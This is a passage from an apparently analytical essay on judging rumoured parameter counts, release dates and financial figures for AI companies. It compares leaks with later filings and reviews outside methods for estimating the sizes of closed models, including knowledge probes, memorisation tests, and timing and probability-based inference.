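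This makes the 6 trillion figure more credible, since Musk can find out the size of his own model. But anyone who had already taken his remarks into account should have ignored the "leak".

The repetition also added mistakes. The November post said that twice the parameters meant twice the training data, which doesn't follow. IBTimes UK wrote that the 200,000 chips in the company's Colossus cluster draw nearly a gigawatt. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) cites a SpaceX stock-market filing that lists more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts at the Colossus 1 site. At that rate, 200,000 chips need about 270 megawatts, so the IBTimes UK figure was more than three times too high, unless the article meant the whole complex or chips that use far more power.

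Musk's statements about his own models need separate records for size and timing. On 7 August 2025 he wrote that Grok 5 would be out before the end of the year, but by the time of the conference he was aiming for the first quarter of 2026. His size figure has a better basis than his dates did, but it described a model still in training.

### The 10 trillion that changed models

Two reports published three weeks apart attributed the same rumoured figure of 10 trillion parameters to different OpenAI models. The first, on 10 August 2026, relayed claims from the X account ChrisGPT and attributed the figure to GPT-6 Astra. The second, published by 凤凰网 on 31 August, attributed it to Bel, a model that OpenAI had supposedly just finished pre-training, and ChrisGPT was again among the sources.

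The later article treats passing 10 trillion as the major advance that sets Bel apart. Although two models can be the same size, that makes little sense if Astra had already passed 10 trillion. Doug's role also changed. In the earlier report, Doug was a separate, even larger model due by the end of the year. In the later one, it was the base on which OpenAI built Astra, and Bel was the very large model due by the end of the year.

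OpenAI's plans may have changed, or the sources may have misunderstood what they heard. The sources may also have known of a large model and a large number and kept guessing how the two were related. In any case, the later story is evidence against the Astra figure, and a forecaster who had raised an estimate in early August should have lowered it again.

According to the article, one reason to trust ChrisGPT is that the account gave the code name Bel six days before. If Bel is a real code name, this would show that the account had access to names, but not that it had access to parameter counts.

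### Rates by kind of claim and by source

Half of the sixteen claims have a clear outcome, and three of those eight were right. Splitting eight outcomes into groups leaves very small numbers, and raw percentages then become silly. All three resolved claims about names were true, but nobody should expect every future one to be. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

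estimated rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

In the formula, n is the number of resolved claims and k is the number confirmed. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before any data came in. It gives 0.5 when there is no data, and the two imaginary cases have little effect once there is plenty. The last column gives the range that contains the true rate with 90 percent probability, on the same assumption.

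| Group | Claims | Resolved | Confirmed | Estimated rate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By kind of claim** | | | | | |
| Name or existence | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.47–0.99 |
| Release date | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.02–0.63 |
| Size | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.03–0.78 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.02–0.63 |
| **By source** | | | | | |
| The developer's leaders | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.02–0.63 |
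| Named outsiders | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.03–0.78 |
| Traces in companies' systems | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.37–0.98 |
| Anonymous accounts and unnamed sources | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10–0.75 |

(The 6 trillion for Grok 5 counts here as Musk's claim, and the hidden text about Mythos 5.5 as a trace.)

It would be foolish to conclude from the lower half of the table that anonymous accounts are more reliable than developers' leaders. They rank higher, but the ranges are far too wide to support that conclusion. Both refuted statements by leaders concerned future products, where plans can change. The one claim that anonymous accounts got right was a name, and traces in companies' systems did well largely because they tend to reveal names. There are too few cases to separate the quality of a source from the difficulty of its claims.

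For claims about size, the estimate of 0.33 comes almost entirely from the formula, which starts at 0.5, and a single refuted claim lowered it from there. This record therefore doesn't give forecasters a usable base rate for rumoured parameter counts of closed models.

Scoring claims as right or wrong also loses information, particularly about dates. The claim that Astra would come out in August was wrong by three days. A forecaster who, on 10 August, spread the release date evenly over the rest of the year would have given a release by 3 September a probability of only 17 percent, so the "refuted" claim correctly suggested an earlier release than that forecast did. Counting the ambiguous claim about Thursday as a success raises the estimated rate for dates from 0.25 to 0.40, and counting it as a failure lowers the rate to 0.20.

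### Which claims get an outcome

More rows would narrow the ranges, but they wouldn't remove a bias in the way claims come to be resolved. Let t be the share of claims that are true, a the probability that a true claim gets confirmed, and b the probability that a false claim gets refuted. Among the resolved claims, the share of true ones is

(t × a) / (t × a + (1 − t) × b)

This equals t only when a and b are the same, and for claims about closed models they seldom are.

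A developer may occasionally deny a false parameter count, but it will hardly ever confirm a true one. In the illustrative example of a developer's reactions, the chance that a claim is resolved is 0.05 if it is true (a) and 0.25 if it is false (b). If half of all claims about size were true, only 17 percent of the resolved ones would be. An outlandish figure such as 100 trillion is also easier to deny than one near the truth, because the denial reveals less about the real size.

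For claims about names, the bias runs in the opposite direction. A true name usually comes out at launch, while a false one can stay unresolved for years because the model might still be coming or the company might have dropped it. If 90 percent of true claims about names and 10 percent of false ones are resolved, then 90 percent of resolved claims would be true even if half of all such claims were false. At those rates, it isn't surprising that all three resolved claims were true.

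A forecaster who doesn't want to guess a and b can still calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. Five of the six claims about size are unresolved, so the real rate is between zero (if all five are false) and 83 percent (if all five are true). For the whole table, it is between 19 and 69 percent.

The table omits claims that have been forgotten, and no calculation on the existing rows can correct for this. An account may post ten code names, delete nine and be remembered for the one it got right. Spectacular failures, such as the 100 trillion claim, are also remembered because people enjoy retelling them. The first effect makes past claims look more accurate and the second makes them look less accurate, and there is no way of knowing which is stronger. The rows also aren't independent, since three of them come from one item about Astra.

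These difficulties are smaller for rumours of company mergers, because newspaper archives preserve the false rumours and a researcher can check whether a deal followed within a fixed period. For model sizes, the closest equivalent is a rumour about a model whose developer later publishes the weights, because anyone can then count the parameters. That sample would have its own bias. Leaks about such models may be more accurate than leaks about closed ones, because a company that intends to publish its weights has less reason to keep the size secret beforehand.

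The better remedy is for forecasters to record each claim when it appears, with its exact wording, its source and the event that would settle it, and to keep every entry whatever happens.

### Press figures for Anthropic's finances

Reporting on Anthropic's finances is a better test because one document settled many claims at once. The company published no accounts until October 2026, and the press relied on unnamed sources and material meant for investors. On 26 October it made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports filed revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025 and $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026.

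Earlier reports of Anthropic's finances had come close to the later figures. According to Smalera, The Wall Street Journal had reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and projected $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit for the second. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported what the company had told investors after the second quarter ended, in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*. Dina (2026) mentions in *Anthropic IPO* a Financial Times figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, which was missing from the first version of the filing.

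Estimates for 2025 varied more. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* printed two of them in one article, $4.2 billion from the Financial Times in the text and $7 billion in a table. The filed figures come from the original S-1 and its November amendment:

| Figure | Press report | Filed figure | Error in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 revenue, Financial Times projection | $4.2 billion | $4.585 billion | 8 percent too low |
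| 2025 revenue, table in Asianet Newsable | $7 billion | $4.585 billion | 53 percent too high |
| First-quarter 2026 revenue | $4.8 billion | about $4.7 billion | about 2 percent too high |
| Second-quarter revenue, projection | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 6 percent too low |
| Second-quarter operating profit, projection | $559 million | $974 million | 43 percent too low |
| Second-quarter revenue, after the quarter | more than $11.5 billion | $11.6 billion | none |
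| Third-quarter revenue | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion | 1 percent too low |

Reports about periods that had already ended were accurate to within about 2 percent. Projections were less accurate, especially for profit. Profit is a small difference between two large numbers, revenue and costs, so modest errors in those can make a profit projection badly wrong. Profit can also change quickly. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss that quarter even though revenue rose again. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* puts the loss at $567 million.

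The $7 billion figure for Anthropic seems to be annualised revenue mislabelled as revenue for the year. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so at a fast-growing company it is far higher than the year's total. The same table lists OpenAI's projected 2025 revenue as $20 billion, although, according to the article's text, Altman was talking about annualised revenue at the end of the year. If the table also used a run rate for Anthropic, the $7 billion may have been accurate as a run rate.

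A May 2025 report changed in the same way when other outlets repeated it. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic's run rate was $1 billion in December 2024, $2 billion around the end of March and $3 billion at the end of May. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2025) opened by stating that the company had revenue of $3 billion. It dated the $1 billion figure to December 2014, years before Anthropic existed, and only later noted that an annualised figure differs from total revenue.

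Readers can check the original figures against the filing. If the run rate rose steadily between those dates and stayed at $3 billion through June, revenue for the first half of 2025 would have been about $1.04 billion. Anthropic reported $1.163 billion, and continued growth in June could explain at least part of the difference. The figures from Reuters' sources were accurate or slightly low. A reader who took the $3 billion as revenue for the half-year so far overestimated it by a factor of more than 2.5.

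Reports about plans and prices belong in a separate category from reports about the past. In November 2025, DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* repeated a Reuters report that the company was aiming for a run rate of $20 to 26 billion in 2026. The run rate reached $81 billion by 31 October. The report may have described the target accurately, but anyone who used it as a forecast was too low by a factor of three to four.

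Press estimates of Anthropic's valuation were too high. In September the press expected the sale to value the company at more than $2 trillion, but the top of the first price range implied about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer. The final price was 6 percent above that range. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources did well on timing. They expected the listing in the week of 16 November, as Dina reported, and the company set its price on the 18th.

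Reuters had the most accurate figures because it saw a copy of the confidential draft in late September. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* carried its report of revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for 2025, a net loss of $42 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. The public filing gave $4.585 billion, $41.965 billion and $8.06 billion. A month later Reuters wrote that the filing had confirmed "a series of Reuters exclusives", in a story that Khaleej Times ran as *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The match shows that the copy was genuine and that Reuters read it correctly, but not how well Reuters judges a source who has no document.

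Even genuine documents can cause confusion. Reuters, citing the draft, reported plans to spend $518 billion on computing and infrastructure. The amended filing of 10 November listed commitments of $900.9 billion. Observer warns against comparing the two figures directly, because much of the larger sum runs until 2045, while the earlier estimate covered a decade.

Some figures remain unresolved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's revenue surge reportedly fuels talk of trillion-dollar valuation* relays a report that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, rose from minus 94 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025. DonanımHaber had reported an expected margin of 50 percent for 2025. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure that year, but that total can't be used to check the margin without knowing how much went to serving customers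 and how much to training.

The 2 percent error is a poor guide to the accuracy of rumours about model size. Anthropic had given its revenue to many investors, who could compare figures and complain if it had misled them, and everyone involved knew that a public filing was coming. The reporters were mostly relaying the company's own statements. Far fewer people learn a model's parameter count, and no regulator requires a company to publish it.

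The way the best reports came about is still a useful guide. If an outlet with this record wrote that its reporter had seen an internal document with a model's parameter count, the claim would deserve much more weight than an anonymous post. Forecasters would still need to ask which model the document described and whether the count was of total or active parameters. Nobody has publicly cited such a document for any of the six claims about size in the table.

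## Measurements from outside that can test a rumoured size

A forecaster without internal documents can still check a rumoured size against measurements that anyone can make by using the model. A bigger model generally costs more to run, takes longer to produce each token and retains more of its training data. Researchers measure these effects on open models, whose parameter counts are known, and use the results to estimate the size of closed ones.

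### Price and speed

How fast chips can read from memory limits how many parameters a model can use to produce each token, as in Patel and Wong's argument about GPT-4. Suppose the chips running one copy of a model can together read 20 trillion bytes a second, and the model produces 100 tokens a second for each user. The chips can then read at most 200 billion bytes per token. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model can use at most 200 billion parameters per token. The price adds a looser limit, because a developer that wants a profit has to charge more than the chips' time costs.

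In December 2024, Epoch AI estimated from GPT-4o's price and speed that the model had about 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of 2 (*Frontier language models have become much smaller*). GPT-4o is now several generations old, but the same reasoning applies to newer models.

The estimate also depends on details that developers keep private. If the developer in the example stored each parameter in half a byte, the same speed would allow 400 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of such estimates at more than a factor of 2 and attributes it to the hardware, the number of users sharing it, the precision of the parameters and the serving software. Prices are even harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra costs a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra did, but OpenAI may have made the model smaller, found a cheaper way to run it or accepted a lower profit.

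Speed also mainly reflects active parameters. Qwen4-Max, with 71 billion active parameters out of 2.4 trillion, could look from its speed like a dense model with well under 100 billion. A low size estimate based on speed therefore doesn't refute a rumour of a high total parameter count.

### Stored facts

Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, estimates a model's size from what it knows. He argues that better training methods can pack more reasoning skill into fewer parameters, but that a model can't work out the year a small town was founded. It has to store the year, which takes parameters. He cites experiments that found models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and a year within a 500-year range takes about 9 bits.

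His test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The easiest questions ask for facts like the capital of Norway. Harder ones ask when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Five open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were used to set the tiers, and none of the six could answer the questions in the top tier.

At 9 bits each, the test's 1,400 facts would fit into fewer than 10,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of a model's memory. The test samples how far a model's knowledge extends into obscure subjects. The size estimate therefore comes from comparing the model with open models, and the theoretical storage limit only explains why that comparison might work.

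The first version, from April 2026, compared 89 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Their scores followed this line:

score = 0.147 × log₁₀(size in billions of parameters) + 0.132

The line accounted for 91.7 percent of the variation in scores (an R-squared of 0.917). Solving the equation for size at GPT-5.5's score of 0.718 gave 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 3.2 to 29 trillion. Because the equation uses the logarithm of size, a score just 0.05 lower would have given 4.4 trillion.

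### The re-analysis

After the 9.7 trillion figure spread on Twitter, Benjamin and Lawrence checked it by re-running the published code. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), they report two serious problems.

The first was in the scoring. A correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, so a model that guessed badly could have a negative score on a hard tier. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess wrongly more often. With negative scores raised to zero, models below 1 billion parameters averaged about 0.05 and models above 500 billion about 0.57. Without that change, the averages were −0.39 and 0.51.

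The floor therefore narrowed the gap between the scores of small and large models. A score 0.1 higher meant a model 4.8 times as large with the floor, but only 2.3 times as large without it. GPT-5.5 lies beyond the largest model used to fit the line, so the flatter line greatly inflated its estimated size.

The second problem was in the questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of them, or 9.4 percent, as ambiguous or wrong. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two researchers with 50 or more citations. For a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica have capes of the same name. The answer key listed the computer scientist Dan Suciu under programming languages, so a model lost a point for naming databases, the subject of his most-cited work.

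Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Removing the floor was enough on its own to lower R-squared from 0.917 to 0.815 and to widen the interval from a factor of 3.0 in either direction to 5.7. The corrected line fits the open models less well overall, but Benjamin and Lawrence also list estimates for individual models of known size:

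| Open model | True size | April estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 billion | 3,121 billion | 680 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 424 billion | 760 billion |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 113 billion | 145 billion |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 34 billion | 23 billion |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 9 billion | 8 billion |

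The corrections improved the estimates for three of the four largest models. Kimi K2.5 is the most relevant because it is closest in size to the leading closed models, and the April method made it look three times too big. However, this isn't a clean test, because Kimi was the reference model for the fifth tier, which raises its score, and because Kimi and the Qwen models helped to fit the line. A reference model's score can be badly misleading. The April method put Gemini 3.1 Pro, another reference model, at 41 trillion parameters, and the corrections reduced that to 4.7 trillion.

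Benjamin and Lawrence say they are quite uncertain whether 1.5 trillion is the true size of GPT-5.5, and they take the large change as evidence that the estimates depend too much on choices of method. They also left some faults in place because they had no time to check every answer by hand. Another fault could affect anyone who re-runs the test. The code recorded failed requests as refusals, so a bad connection could make a model look smaller. Lawrence discovered this when his account ran out of credit and GPT-4o mini appeared to refuse every hard question.

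Three of the paper's findings passed every check. Scores on obscure facts rise steadily with the logarithm of model size, a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count predicts its score better than its active parameter count does, and newer open models score no higher than older ones of the same size. The people who ran the checks think the basic idea is sound and would like to see someone carry it out more rigorously.

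### Li's revised version

Li accepted both criticisms in a revision made in July 2026 or later. He removed 89 questions, added models to bring the total to 93, and stopped deducting points for wrong answers, so no score can be negative and the floor makes no difference. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

The revision also shows how far the scoring rule alone can move that estimate:

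| Points for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R-squared | Interval factor | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no effect | 0.910 | 3.2 | 4.7 trillion |
| −0.5 | yes | 0.935 | 2.7 | 4.6 trillion |
| −0.5 | no | 0.905 | 3.3 | 2.2 trillion |
| −1 | yes | 0.934 | 2.7 | 4.9 trillion |
| −1 | no | 0.830 | 5.4 | 1.5 trillion |
| −2 | yes | 0.920 | 3.0 | 4.4 trillion |
| −2 | no | 0.723 | 9.9 | 0.97 trillion |

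The row with −1 and no floor gives 1.5 trillion, the same figure Benjamin and Lawrence found. This supports their arithmetic but provides little independent evidence about the model, because both calculations use the same benchmark. The row with −1 and a floor uses the April scoring rule but gives 4.9 trillion, half the April figure. Li reports that removing the ambiguous questions changed individual estimates by less than 5 percent, so most of that drop presumably comes from other changes between the versions.

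He defends the rule without deductions because it is the simplest and nobody can adjust it to get the answer they want. That is a good reason to settle on a rule in advance, but he chose this one after the first results were public, and its estimate is near the top of the table. The lowest estimates, however, come from the rules that fit the open models worst. The rules with an R-squared above 0.9 give estimates for GPT-5.5 of between 2.2 and 4.9 trillion parameters.

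Suppose one rumour is that GPT-5.5 has 10 trillion parameters and another is that it has 2 trillion. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the April estimate gives a likelihood ratio of 16 to 1 in favour of 10 trillion. The corrected estimate gives 5 to 1 in favour of 2 trillion, and the revised estimate gives 1.2 to 1 in favour of 10 trillion, which is almost no evidence either way. A forecaster who updated fully on the April estimate would have become far too confident in the larger rumour.

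The revised rule is also biased, because it gives a model that refuses to answer the same score as one that doesn't know. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 percent. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15 percent of the questions and the newer one refused 85 percent. The revised line would put the older model at 1.1 trillion parameters and the newer one at about 50 billion. Li attributes most such gaps to refusals and treats estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

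Deducting points for wrong answers shifts the bias against models that guess. GPT-4.1 almost never refuses to answer, and its estimated size falls from 2.2 to 1.2 trillion parameters when it loses a point for each wrong answer. Any choice of penalty therefore favours some developers' models over others.

The revised method works fairly well for open models. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the rest, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 percent of estimates were within a factor of 2. But some estimates were far off. The method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at seven times its true size and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at 18 billion.

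Errors are probably larger for the models forecasters care about most, because hardly any open models are that big. At the top end, the line is fitted to only two sizes, 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters. The 1.6-trillion model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was estimated at about a tenth of its real size when it answered without reasoning first. An estimate of 4.7 trillion assumes that the line stays straight well beyond 1.6 trillion.

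### Memorised texts

Nikolić gives a model fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 famous works, including *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and counts how often it supplies the correct next word. Larger models do so more often. The method uses no obscure questions or judges. Testing one model takes 123,000 prompts.

This produces 444 accuracy figures per model. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, combines them into one number, z, that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. On 19 dense open models, size in billions of parameters followed 41.2 × e^(0.62z), with an R-squared of 0.95. When he left a model out of the fit, its estimate was always within a factor of 2 of its true size.

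The formula comes from dense models, and closed models may be mixtures of experts, so he claims only a lower bound on their size. That bound is either half the formula's estimate or the size of the largest dense open model that the closed model clearly beats at this task, whichever is higher.

On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, this bound never exceeded the true size, but it ranged from 11 to 86 percent of it. The lowest percentage came from a 1-trillion-parameter Xiaomi model, with a bound of 111 billion. The highest came from WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion parameters and a bound of 151 billion. The formula gave 302 billion for WizardLM-2, so the bound stayed below the true size only because that estimate was halved. The bound is a cautious rule, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for the next model.

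GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion. If the same percentages apply to them, their true sizes could be anywhere from about 130 billion to 1 trillion. The bounds are identical because 111 billion is the size of Cohere's Command A, the largest dense model that each of the three clearly beat, so Nikolić reads too much into them when he takes them as a sign that OpenAI had stopped making its models larger. The formula's estimates for the three models are also close together, at 122 to 163 billion, but he considers such estimates unreliable for mixtures of experts.

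The method assumes that all developers train on these texts to a similar extent. To check this, for each model, he ranked the texts by how well it predicted them. The rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.91 between models, compared with 0.43 for four obscure texts. A developer could still break the assumption by training a model not to reproduce famous books, which would make the model look smaller.

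A lower bound on a model's size can refute a rumour that the model is tiny, but not one that it is enormous. The comparison with dense models can't test a claim of 10 trillion parameters either, because the largest model in the set has 405 billion.

### Timing and restricted outputs

Another approach measures the model's structure instead of its memory. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is called the hidden dimension. The model calculates its scores for all possible next tokens from this list. There may be over 100,000 scores per prompt, but across many prompts they can vary in only as many independent ways as the list has entries, so anyone who collects enough scores can work out the hidden dimension.

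*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two groups, one led by Carlini and the other by Finlayson, measured closed models from outside in 2024. Both relied on a feature that let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Most commercial providers have since restricted such features, perhaps in response.

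Ellis and colleagues show that outsiders can still recover some of the information. Their method, NightVision, needs only the probability of each token the model actually produces and the time before the first token appears. It uses the probabilities to find the hidden dimension, then uses the response time to find the number of layers and the total size, because a model with more or wider layers takes longer to process a prompt.

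In tests on 32 open models, the estimated hidden dimension was off by 23 percent on average, and by 9 percent for mixtures of experts. The estimate was exactly right for four models and within 10 percent for twelve. For models above 3 billion parameters, estimates of the number of layers and the total size were off by about 53 percent on average when the hidden dimension was accurate.

An error in the estimated hidden dimension produces a larger error in the estimated size. A dense model has roughly 12 × layers × (hidden dimension)² parameters, so an estimate of the hidden dimension that is 23 percent too high inflates the size estimate by about 51 percent. In a mixture of experts, the formula leaves out the additional sub-networks, and response time mainly reflects the active sub-networks.

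Cost is another obstacle. Ellis and colleagues found that models with billions of parameters require more than 200 billion tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, that many tokens would cost from $1.6 million if all were input to $8 million if all were output. This also assumes that OpenAI reveals the necessary probabilities. On a commercial service, outsiders also don't know which chips are in use, and queues add to the response time. NightVision may be more useful to a competitor or a security team than to a forecaster.

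### What the methods have in common

Three of the four methods have produced a figure for GPT-4o:

| Method | Size of GPT-4o | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Price and speed, December 2024 | 200 billion | 100–400 billion |
| Stored facts, April 2026 version | 720 billion | 240 billion–2.2 trillion |
| Stored facts, revised version | about 390 billion | 120 billion–1.2 trillion |
| Memorised texts | at least 111 billion | no upper limit |

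(The revised figure follows from the model's score of 65.4 percent.) All four ranges include sizes from 240 to 400 billion parameters. That is mildly reassuring, but ranges this wide overlap easily, and two of the rows come from the same benchmark.

The revised line can also test two older claims. GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent, which corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, with a range up to 2.0 trillion. The popular figure of 1.8 trillion is just inside that range, so the result is weak evidence against it, and Li may not have tested the original model. His estimate for Grok 4 is 2.0 trillion, and the difference between that and the 3 trillion figure that apparently comes from Musk is well within the method's error.

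All four methods rely on what researchers know about open models, and closed ones may differ. A model trained longer on rare material could store more facts per parameter, which would make it look bigger than it is. Even among open models, those in the GLM family appear about three times their true size. Li found no change in facts per parameter across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, so the age of the comparison models seems to be a minor problem. But that finding can't show whether OpenAI's training data resembles other developers' data.

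Such differences also make separate methods err in the same direction. Richer training data would raise a model's score on both obscure facts and famous texts, so agreement between those two methods is weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and an estimate from speed.

Qwen4-Max would be a good test case because it is a closed model whose size is public. If researchers fixed all four methods in advance and ran them on it, they would learn how well each works on a large commercial model, and whether its estimate is closer to the 2.4 trillion total parameters or the 71 billion active ones.

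The distinction between total and active parameters complicates all of these measurements. Total size explains 67 percent of the variation in Li's scores for mixtures of experts, and active size explains 41 percent. Benjamin and Lawrence attribute part of this gap to most of the models having similar numbers of active parameters. Active size was only about 13 percent worse than total size when measured by prediction error on the April data. So a score for stored facts reflects total size more than active size, but doesn't isolate it. A model whose speed suggests 200 billion parameters and whose stored facts suggest 2 trillion could have 200 billion active parameters and 2 trillion in total.

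Researchers may also adjust a method until it agrees with a rumour, without meaning to deceive anyone. Someone who expects 5 trillion parameters and gets 1.5 trillion will look for a mistake in the code, but may stop checking if the result is 4.9 trillion. There is no sign that Li did this, but his table shows how much room the scoring rule leaves for such adjustments. An estimate adjusted in this way is in effect a copy of the rumour, so the formula for copied reports applies. If there is a 20 percent chance that a researcher would have kept adjusting until the result matched, the match has a likelihood ratio of at most 5, however precise the method looks.

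People can also base a rumour on an outside estimate. The estimate of 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 had been circulating for months when the rumour of 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra appeared in August. Nothing shows that one led to the other, but a person inventing a size for OpenAI's next model could easily have rounded up the last number they saw. Forecasters should check whether a rumour is older than the measurement that seems to confirm it, and whether the researcher knew of the rumour when choosing the method.

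## Rumoured figures in estimates of training compute

Forecasters use a model's size mainly to calculate training compute, which then goes into trend lines, cost estimates and arguments about which models a law covers. People have used the GPT-4 figures that leaked in 2023 for all of these purposes, often without knowing where they came from.

### The arithmetic of the GPT-4 leak

SemiAnalysis had reserved its detailed figures for subscribers, but somebody soon posted them on Twitter. Alan Thompson's LifeArchitect page *GPT-4* (2023) has a copy of the tweet, which its author later deleted. The tweet describes GPT-4 as a mixture of 16 experts with about 111 billion parameters each, plus about 55 billion parameters that every token uses. Two experts reportedly process each token. OpenAI supposedly trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats, and used about 25,000 of Nvidia's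 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.

With the standard rule, the first set of numbers gives:

total parameters: 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 1.83 trillion

active parameters: 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 277 billion

training compute: 6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware offers another route. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the usual 16-bit format. The leak puts utilisation, the fraction of that peak which the training run achieved, at 32 to 36 percent. With the middle of each range:

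25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.34 = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Both calculations start from the same leak, so this match shows only that the leaked numbers are consistent with one another, not that they are correct.

Even the consistency of the leaked figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the fields in its database, defines utilisation as the operations a training run used divided by the most the hardware could have performed, so calculating it requires already knowing the training compute. If we calculate the training compute from the leak's rounded figure of 280 billion active parameters and divide it by the chips' capacity, we get 36 percent for 90 days and 32 percent for 100 days, which is exactly the leaked range. Whoever supplied the utilisation figure therefore probably derived it from the parameters and tokens, in which case the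 hardware estimate just reverses the same calculation. OpenAI's own engineers would calculate utilisation this way too, so the match isn't evidence that the figures were invented either.

Meta's Llama 2 70B allows a more useful comparison because Meta published both the number of training tokens and the chip-hours. The 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens give 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The 1.72 million hours on A100s give 7.7 × 10²³ if we assume 40 percent utilisation, a typical value that was not chosen to make the results match. The two results differ by only 9 percent, though they could easily have been far apart.

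A forecaster can apply the same check to GPT-4 by replacing the leaked utilisation with Epoch AI's typical range of 30 to 50 percent. The hardware figures then imply 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate from parameters and tokens falls within that range. The leak passes this check, but anyone who knew the subject well enough to invent it could have chosen figures that agreed.

The most common mistake is probably to use the total parameter count. Many people know only the famous figure of 1.8 trillion. Multiplying 6 × 1.83 trillion × 13 trillion gives 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is nearly seven times too high.

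The copies also contain smaller errors. The tweet gives 560 trillion operations for producing one token, but twice 280 billion is 560 billion, so its figure is a thousand times too high. It also puts the cost at about $63 million at $1 per chip-hour, which implies 105 days on 25,000 chips. Thompson's one-line summary lists 15 experts of 120 billion parameters. He seems to have mixed up the numbers, since the tweet mentions 120 layers and says that OpenAI split the model 15 ways across its chips during training. The mistake is hard to notice because 15 × 120 billion also comes to 1.8 trillion.

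An earlier version of the rumour, from Hotz, had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) presents the SemiAnalysis figures as confirming most of what people like Hotz had shared. The total parameter counts, 1.76 and 1.83 trillion, are within 4 percent of each other. But if two of Hotz's eight experts processed each token, the active parameters would come to at least 440 billion and the training compute to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 50 percent more than the SemiAnalysis figures imply. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the programming library PyTorch, replied to Hotz that he might have heard the same, and guessed that people were sharing such information privately. If so, the two versions may well have a common origin.

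### Epoch AI's methods and labels

Epoch AI estimates training compute by counting operations when it knows a model's active parameters and training tokens. It prefers this to estimating from the hardware and the length of the training run, which usually requires a guess about utilisation. For GPT-4 it used the hardware method and estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If neither kind of detail is available, Epoch AI uses benchmark scores. It collects scores for models whose training compute it knows and fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute for each benchmark. It then uses each curve to find how much compute a model would need to match the closed model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks.

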